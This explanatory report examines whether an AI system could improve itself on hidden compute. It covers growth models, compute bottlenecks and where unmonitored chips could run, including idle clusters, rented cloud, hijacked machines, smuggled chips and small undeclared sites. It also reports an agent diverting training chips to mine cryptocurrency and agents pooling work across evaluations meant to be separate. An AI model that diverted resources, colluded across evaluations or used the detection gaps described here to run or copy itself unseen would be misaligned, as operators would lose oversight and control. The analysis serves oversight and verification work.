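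Growth can still be faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every month. A system that improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on would eventually outgrow any exponential, but it would never become infinite. Earlier models made this kind of growth look rare because they assumed that the speed of progress depends on a fixed power of *A*. Ord finds that when improvements arrive in rounds, we should expect this kind of growth from a loop with increasing returns.

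A rough calculation shows how much the length of a round matters. If improved versions in the accelerating case joined the research only once every three months, the system would reach only about a 16-fold improvement after 17 months, compared with 512-fold in the original calculation. It would take about 27 months to reach 512-fold. That is still very fast, but an operator would have ten more months to notice.

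Rounds may also get shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) argues that experiments and training runs could keep getting faster, because better algorithms have already made both more efficient. Ord agrees that rounds can shrink a good deal but expects each kind of round to reach a minimum length. An AI system can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. But this changes only a small part of what makes the system a good researcher, and the gains soon run out if the model stays the same.

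He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would first be exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI took over and the rounds became shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would be exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the system approached some limit.

Self-improvement can be dangerous even if it doesn't keep speeding up. If AI progress became ten times faster and then held that pace, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes. An operator can't time the rounds of a loop it hasn't noticed, but it can get some idea from its own projects of how short they could be.

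### Can the loop accelerate while people still do some of the research?

The worked cases begin when AI systems do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could become strong enough before then. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up even though human staff and compute stay the same, and they follow an improvement around the loop in three steps:

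1. **Research effort improves algorithms.** In recent years algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled each year. So doubling the effort has bought about one doubling of efficiency.
2. **Better algorithms make AI more capable.** On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
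3. **More capable AI adds to research effort.** Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct data on this step, so they calculate how large the effect would have to be.

Self-improvement keeps a steady pace if each point on the index adds about 15% to research effort. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which would then roughly double research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. If each point adds more than that, self-improvement speeds up.

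Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16-point rise from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to its later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even that estimate works out to a compound gain of only about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

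The loop was therefore probably not sustaining itself over that period as a whole. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest points may already have a larger effect than the average, which would put the loop closer to the threshold than the 9% figure suggests.

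Acceleration can also stop, because AI systems are better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. Some improvements also have a low limit. If the basic programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as fast.

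Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations *growth spurts*, and expect the largest gains where changes are easy to test. A hidden system might likewise improve quickly for a while by making those changes, then get stuck on the rest.

### More researchers or better ones?

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. For example, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

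Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on them. The tasks depend on each other, so a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving only capability spreads the same compute over more tasks. The loop can accelerate indefinitely only if both improve fast enough, and its pace is limited by whichever improves more slowly.

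Tadepalli measures efficiency by comparing how fast the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen with how fast research staff has grown. The cost has fallen about 2.5-fold a year and staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After subtracting the part of the trend that comes from growing compute, Tadepalli puts the capability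 returns at 3.45.

Both central estimates meet the condition, but they are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the draws. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs exactly.

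The model includes a fixed number of human researchers, who do whatever AI can't. In the model, research output falls to zero if any task is left undone. A system on hidden compute has no human researchers, so to improve itself it must either do every necessary task at least tolerably well or take the missing pieces from work people do for other purposes. The operator's open project can start to accelerate earlier, because its staff can do the tasks that AI can't.

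Tadepalli doesn't apply the model to fully automated research, where the limit set by human tasks disappears and the efficiency returns take the place of *r* in the growth equation. A value of 1.07 would mean very gentle acceleration. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would take about seven and a half years to become ten times as fast. Progress can therefore be above the threshold and still be far too slow to surprise an operator, though small errors in the estimate make a large difference to the speed.

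### What a system loses by working alone

The models discussed so far treat AI research as a single loop, but laboratories learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) examines how this affects the threshold. Its central quantity compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. As with the reproduction number of an infectious disease (how many people one infected person goes on to infect), the threshold is 1. Above it, the effect of a small improvement grows from round to round, and below it the effect dies away.

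Several laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each would be below it alone. In an invented example, two laboratories make the same improvement, worth one unit to each. After one round, each gets back 0.7 units from its own research and 0.4 from what it learns from the other. Each now has 1.1 units, more than the original one, so the gains keep growing. If the laboratories stopped exchanging ideas, each would get back only 0.7 units, and the gains would fade.

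A hidden system is like the isolated laboratory. Even if it reads published research, others can't build on the discoveries it keeps secret, so it can't learn from their improvements. This is a disadvantage if exchange between laboratories is important, but nobody has measured how important it is.

Burtsev also finds that the threshold is hard to see from outside. Just above it, the effect of each improvement grows so slowly that the loop looks like ordinary progress. Money, chips and staff can also produce rapid progress in a loop that is still below the threshold. An operator that looked only at rising test scores could misjudge which side of the threshold a loop is on. To tell, it would need to know how much each generation of AI adds to the research on the next, and how quickly that research is getting harder.

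### A forecast of how much progress fits into a year

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used this kind of model to make a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate that if AI systems could fully automate AI research, there would be about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

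For scale, three years separated the language model GPT-2 from ChatGPT. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also measures progress in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. At recent rates, effective compute grows 1,000-fold in three years and a million-fold in six. By one estimate, a million-fold increase might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI researcher, each of which would think four times as fast and be considerably more capable.

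Several assumptions lie behind the percentages:

- Compute stays constant, and only software improves.
- Half of recent AI progress came from software and half from additional compute. Software alone must therefore advance six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one.
- The amount of AI research labour rises in proportion to the quality of the software.
- Software can improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before it reaches its limits.

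Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including *r* and the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. The percentages are the shares of these runs that passed each mark. They depend on the ranges chosen for those quantities, which for *r* was 0.4 (strong fading) to 3.6 (very rapid acceleration).

A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would take the formal presentation as evidence for the forecast, although the inputs are crude estimates. The criticism is fair, because running a calculation many times shows what follows from the guesses without making them more accurate. The 60% is best read as the considered opinion of two people who have worked through the consequences of their assumptions.

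The forecast also depends on generation time. In the accelerating case above, software quality rises about 1,000-fold in the ten months after the second doubling, and the last of those ten doublings takes only a week. Progress can be that fast only if improved systems start contributing to the research within days, or if each round of improvement brings several doublings. The forecast also assumes that the automated researchers have the compute of a leading AI company, which a hidden system would struggle to match.

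## How much computing power does self-improvement need?

A hidden system would have only a small part of a leading company's chips. How much this would slow it down depends on what AI research uses chips for, and most of the work is finding out which ideas succeed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and similar work.

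A developer that already knows what works can skip much of this exploration and copy the result with a fraction of the original compute. A hidden system could save compute this way too, by using published methods or its operator's. But it would have to do its own research to get ahead, because copying only helps it keep up.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs labour, meaning thinking by people or AI systems, and compute for experiments. Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other, as with taxis and drivers. Labour and compute could plausibly be either. Good researchers can design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early, but eventually somebody has to test whether an idea works.

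Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The usual formula for research effort, with labour *L* and compute *K* equally important, is

effort = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

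At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. In the following example, a project starts with one unit each of compute and labour, which gives an effort of 1, and then adds only labour.

| Elasticity | Effort with 100 units of labour | Effort with 10,000 units of labour | Limit, however much labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 | 100 | None |
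| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the effort. Each new idea would still be harder to find than the last, so progress would soon slow again. This is the *compute bottleneck* objection to a software intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an explosion with an elasticity below 1 would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

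### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how research compute per employee changed with wages and the price of compute.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. If compute and labour were complements, the share spent on staff should have grown instead, so that a lack of labour didn't limit the use of the cheap compute. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

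The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the company's largest training runs. These runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on research compute, as one would expect if labour could not replace large experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution is now −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

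The bottleneck in the second version remains even as algorithms improve. Better algorithms make both experiments and the largest training runs more productive, so the standard an experiment has to meet also rises.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of large experiments that a company could run is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculate the price of compute. A different method lowers it to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

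Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. More cheaply, companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Which version fits a hidden system depends on what it is trying to improve. If it is trying to train or run a model as capable as itself with less computing power, it can keep its experiments the same size, and they will need less computing power as its methods improve. A system trying to overtake its operator's largest models needs methods that work at their scale, so the second version is more relevant to it.

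### The case against a hard bottleneck

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains why he doubts the objection that limited compute would prevent such an explosion. Sceptics had borrowed an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, that value caps software progress at about six times its current speed unless compute grows. The cap is very sensitive to the elasticity, rising from 4 times the current speed at 0.67 to 32 times at 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91.

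Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. A sixfold limit, for example, would apply even to trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could improve every part of the process and learn more from smaller experiments. AI research offers much more room for that kind of improvement than a washing machine factory does. But he bases these figures on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

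He also points out that economists' estimates are messy and usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of many thousands. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but it doesn't show that the true elasticity is higher, because a bottleneck could also be more severe outside the range economists have observed.

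Estimates over longer periods tend to find easier substitution, perhaps because businesses reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days. In principle, enough of them could even work through an experiment's calculations in their heads. A hidden system would gain less from this, because its thinking runs on the same chips as its experiments, and working through a calculation in words takes far more computing than running it.

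The economic data also cover changes in the number of workers, not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. This suggests that ability matters a great deal, though the sample is small and the guesses are about researchers who have a large company's chips. Researchers may also get much of their skill at choosing experiments from seeing the results of many earlier ones.

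He also replies that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. One objection is that only experiments near the largest scale count. He answers that the world can run fewer of these than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is his best historical argument, but it assumes that the progress came from researchers' discoveries. If much of it came from using a few old discoveries at ever larger scale, progress could continue without many large experiments as long as training runs kept growing.

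Finally, Davidson argues that AI has many routes to improvement, and that it is enough for one of them to work without much compute. Researchers might extrapolate from small tests, build better scaffolds or let models generate their own training data. But a route that needs little compute may speed up progress only temporarily.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck makes little difference until the supply of AI labour is about 100,000 times as large as the human contribution. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 in less than a year. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives progress on roughly that scale about a 15% chance, so their probabilities are closer than their arguments suggest. Both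 estimates are for a project with a large company's compute.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

*Scale-dependent innovations*, such as the Transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. To measure their contribution, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) first replaced the modern components of a small Transformer with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than half.

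They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If this trend holds up to the scale of 2023's training runs, the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. Developers also learned to divide compute better between model size and training data, which cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at that scale but very little in small runs.

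A revised version of the study puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, about half the figure that Tadepalli used. Scale-dependent changes still account for nearly all of it. At small scales, the total gain was less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that the team didn't test.

If future progress follows this pattern, a system running on a pocket of hidden computing power would miss much of the benefit of such methods and might fail to recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with large benefits at scale can look only modestly useful, or even harmful, in a small test. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

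However, the Transformer shows that researchers can find a major scale-dependent innovation on small machines. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists one machine with eight chips for the original 2017 paper. Together, the chips had less than a tenth of the nominal speed of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s. One H100 could repeat all the training in that paper in roughly a day. The Transformer's advantage over older designs was already noticeable in those experiments, though it later became much larger.

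Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that developers used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. This estimate counts only the experiments in the published papers. It leaves out most failed attempts, the earlier research that each paper built on, and much of the later work that showed the methods held up in large models. These omissions matter a lot for a hidden system, which would need computing power for its own failed attempts. Requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. That is still a hundredth to a tenth of the hardware that developers used to train leading models in 2025.

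The evidence for scale dependence also has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, and their figures for 2023 apply to runs about 100,000 times larger than their largest LSTM runs. They did not test better training data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the recent progress. He notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explain more easily than scale does. If data are the main source of progress, having few chips would hold a hidden system back less, provided it could tell good data from bad in small tests.

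### What could 0.1% of a developer's compute do?

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error in either direction. OpenAI's inference compute can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat that amount as one researcher's daily output and divide the 10 trillion tokens by it.

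The method comes from an earlier calculation by Epoch AI, which covered only tasks that AI systems could already do. Chan and colleagues apply it to future systems that match the best human researchers, and assume that these systems need no more computing power to run than current ones. If they needed ten times as much, the workforce would be a tenth of the size.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A hidden pocket containing 0.1% of that compute would be worth roughly $50 million a year. It could run about 20,000 AI researchers, more than the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ.

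Experiments are a much bigger problem. A test that occupies all of the developer's chips for one day would take the pocket 1,000 days, or almost three years, and would leave no chips to run its 20,000 researchers during that time. If the pocket divides its chips equally between researchers and experiments, it can run 10,000 researchers, but the test takes 2,000 days.

In the formula for research effort, the result depends heavily on the elasticity. The next table compares the pocket with a company that has 5,000 human researchers (an invented figure) and uses all its chips for experiments. It assumes that labour and compute are equally important, as before, and that the pocket divides its chips optimally. The last column shows how long the pocket would take to double software quality if the company takes 4.5 months and progress is proportional to effort.

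| Elasticity | Share of the pocket's chips used for thinking | Research effort compared with the company | Time for one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | Nearly all | About 100% | 4.5 months |
| 1 (borderline) | Half | 3% | 12 years |
| 0.5 (complements) | Less than 2% | 0.2% | About 190 years |

At an elasticity of 2, the pocket would match the company while running almost no experiments. This is hard to believe and shows the danger of applying the formula so far outside the conditions of the original data. At the other two values, the pocket would be much too slow to surprise anyone. A larger workforce would make little difference if labour and compute are complements. With 200,000 AI researchers instead of 20,000, the effort in the bottom row would still be about 0.2%.

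Effort in this formula grows in proportion to the pocket's size, so a larger pocket would help the hidden system in every case. With 10% of the developer's chips, the hidden system's effort would be about three times the company's at an elasticity of 1, but still only a fifth of the company's at 0.5. But if the company openly used the same AI researchers on the remaining 90%, it would have nine times as many of them as the hidden system and nine times as much compute for experiments.

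Training a new model from scratch would be even harder. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, which is ten times the smaller pocket's annual budget, without accounting for cheaper chips and better algorithms. The AI could still try to use the pocket to improve the existing model.

### Improvements that need few chips

Some improvements reduce the computing power a model needs to run without changing what it can do. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no calculation to develop, and several of these were faster ways to get mathematically identical results. Developers can check such a change without training a large model, although some changes need a short test on many chips. One method of spreading a model's training across chips took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. With a more efficient model, a hidden system could run more AI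 researchers and have more computing power left for experiments.

A system could also train a smaller model to imitate it, a technique called *distillation*. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Training it took 3% of the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation produces a copy that has roughly the same ability and needs less compute to run, but it doesn't offer a way to surpass the original.

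The system can also make the model more capable without any training, by rewriting its own instructions (prompts), giving itself better tools or improving its scaffold. Or it can train the existing model a little further on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming problems. According to a 2023 estimate that Ho cites, a single improvement of these kinds usually raised performance by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. For the first reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem before answering, the gain on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about 10 times more training compute, according to a 2025 estimate.

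These are large gains for little training, but a hidden copy of a 2026 model would already have most of them. It would need to find new improvements, and their combined gain may be smaller than the separate figures suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements in their small models, the total gain was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold they would have got by multiplying the individual gains. Longer reasoning also takes more inference compute, so a hidden pocket of computing power that used it could run fewer AI researchers at once.

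Automated searches for improvements have had mixed results so far. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that in 2025 found better algorithms for training language models and cut training time by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI systems working independently on algorithms may quickly reach diminishing returns, a pattern many people had noticed informally. Chan and colleagues think that repeatedly training the same model further might avoid long training runs, but they are unsure how far this can go.

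## Where could computing power run unseen, and how much of it?

The hidden pocket in the last example, 0.1% of OpenAI's compute, was worth about $50 million a year. *Orion-100B*, Cruz's account of an experiment in training a model on scattered machines, puts the mid-2026 price of renting eight of Nvidia's current B200 chips at about $50 an hour. At that price, $50 million rents about 900 chips for a year, so an operator would have to overlook roughly that many chips to miss the pocket.

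The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its IT power, the power available to the computing hardware, at 946 megawatts. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts. Company filings list at least 440,000 chips at Colossus 2, so 1,000 chips need about 2.15 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.2 to 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), for a total of 2.6 to 3 megawatts. The 1,000 chips would therefore use a great deal of power for an office building, but only a 440th of Colossus 2's IT power.

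Estimates of larger stocks are usually in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100 chips that would have the same nominal speed. One chip at Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### Spare capacity in the operator's own clusters

Some chips in any large cluster stand idle, and others run jobs that are recorded incorrectly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) suggests that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods, but gives no number. If even 1% (an illustrative figure) of the chips in a cluster the size of Colossus 2 were idle or running incorrectly recorded jobs, that would be 4,400 chips, almost five times as many as in the $50 million pocket.

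Companies have good reason to look for such chips. Those 4,400 chips and their share of the site account for about $360 million of Colossus 2's estimated $35.8 billion cost. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a training method that can use spare capacity in any location and combine chips of different generations. As operators put more of their idle chips to work, fewer remain for other uses.

The records that should reveal unauthorised use all have gaps. Using a chip the company already owns produces no new bill. Job records show which project requested the chips and how it described the work, but the description may be false or out of date. Power meters show that chips are busy, which is normal in a heavily used cluster. Network monitoring can catch data that crosses a boundary, but a job may run entirely on one side.

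Responsibility can also be divided among companies. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site. The owner of a shared site can see the hardware and the electricity use, while each tenant knows what its own jobs are supposed to do. Unless they share this information, neither has a complete view of how the site is being used.

An operator could test whether a job's description is true by running the described job again, since the results should differ if the original job did something else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI, and three of them would have inspectors rerun declared jobs in this way. But every rerun takes chips away from research, so operators would probably check only a sample.

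Operators have already lost sight of what their own chips were doing. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an AI agent being trained by a team affiliated with Alibaba diverted some of the training chips to mining cryptocurrency until a firewall triggered an alarm. In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, by Chan and colleagues' count, pooled their work across evaluations that were meant to be separate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign appeared on May 12, and the alert that exposed the activity came on July 19. Neither case involved self-improvement. In both, the operators had started the jobs and knew where the agents and chips were, yet in the second case 68 days passed between the first sign and the alert.

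### Rented machines

Cloud companies have far more chips for rent than any one cluster holds. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers can rent roughly 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts with about 20 million sold between 2022 and the end of 2025, then subtracts sales to China, sales to companies without a cloud business, and the chips set aside for leading American developers. Each step involves guesswork, but even half of 9 million would be very large.

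Rented chips are easier to notice than idle ones because they cost money by the hour. At the price Cruz gives, 1,000 B200 chips cost about $6,250 an hour, or $4.5 million a month. If the operator pays, the charge appears on an invoice, and a careful finance department could find it within a billing period. However, it may be a small item on a long invoice. OpenAI planned to spend more than $4.5 million an hour on compute in 2026.

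If somebody else pays for the computing power, the operator receives no invoice. The cloud company knows which account is using its machines, but usually has no reason to ask which AI system is running on them or who is responsible for it. Identity checks on cloud customers would help connect the account to the system and whoever is responsible for it. Koopmanschap and Barten found such checks in only two of the eight proposals.

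### Hijacked computers

Criminals sometimes take over other people's computers and run their own programs on them. Folding@home, the largest collaborative computing project so far, gives some idea of how much AI work such machines could do. Its volunteers let their computers simulate the movements of proteins for medical research. Epoch AI puts the network's peak speed at 2.43 billion billion calculations a second. That matches the rated speed of about 500 of the chips in Colossus 2, although the comparison is rough because those chips reach that speed only with low-precision numbers.

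A network that kept up this speed for 100 days could do about as many calculations as it took to train GPT-4 or other models of that generation. But Folding@home's participants had installed the software and wanted it to run. Hijacked machines drop out when an owner investigates a slow computer or a high electricity bill, or when a security company finds the intruding program. The people most likely to notice don't work for the AI system's operator and may not know that an AI is involved.

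A copy of a model has to leave the operator's network before it can run on somebody else's machines, and the operator's best chance to notice is during that transfer. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and network monitoring can catch a transfer of that size. If it doesn't, the operator has no bill, job record or power reading that would reveal the copy later. The same is true of a copy on rented machines that someone else pays for.

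### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling shows how many chips can disappear from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

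Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI guessed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with 25% as the middle value, partly because about a quarter of tax evasion does. After a discount for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, this gives a total of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rely partly on the same press reports.

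Other evidence points to a large trade. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The offers implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

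Manufacturers, customs officials and prosecutors would normally notice hidden computing power, but they can notice it late. In one case that Epoch AI cites, a cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

Buyers of smuggled chips in China often pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and presumably know where their chips are. These chips become hidden compute, as the scenario requires, only if the buyer loses track of what runs on them. Smuggling makes this somewhat easier, because a company with illegal chips has a reason to leave them out of its inventory and keep inspectors away. It also makes the official number of chips in a country a poor guide to how much computing power could be running there.

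### Undeclared data centres

Outsiders can look for the buildings, electricity and cooling that chips need, and for the chips' owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million would be a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

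Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, covered sites with only 15% of those chips. But the method works well for the sites it covers. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers in a satellite image of Colossus 2 and concluded that they could support about 200 megawatts. It has done similar work in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

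Small sites are much harder to recognise, mainly because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten work through three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Where else such equipment is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
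| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

In a test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt threshold depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. With current chips and overheads, a site reaches 10 megawatts with 3,300 to 3,900 chips. A separate building with 1,000 chips would therefore probably escape a satellite search.

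Data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. They use about the same amount of power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines alone. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

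Sites that generate their own power don't appear in a utility's records. Scher and Thiergart calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. But generating equipment can reveal a site. Epoch AI, for example, used Colossus 2's own gas turbines to check its estimate of the site's power.

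Deliberate concealment makes every method less reliable. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining satellite and infrared images with inspections and suppliers' records, because data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips. They expect sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden to be hard to detect with these methods. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data centre big enough to train a leading model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide.

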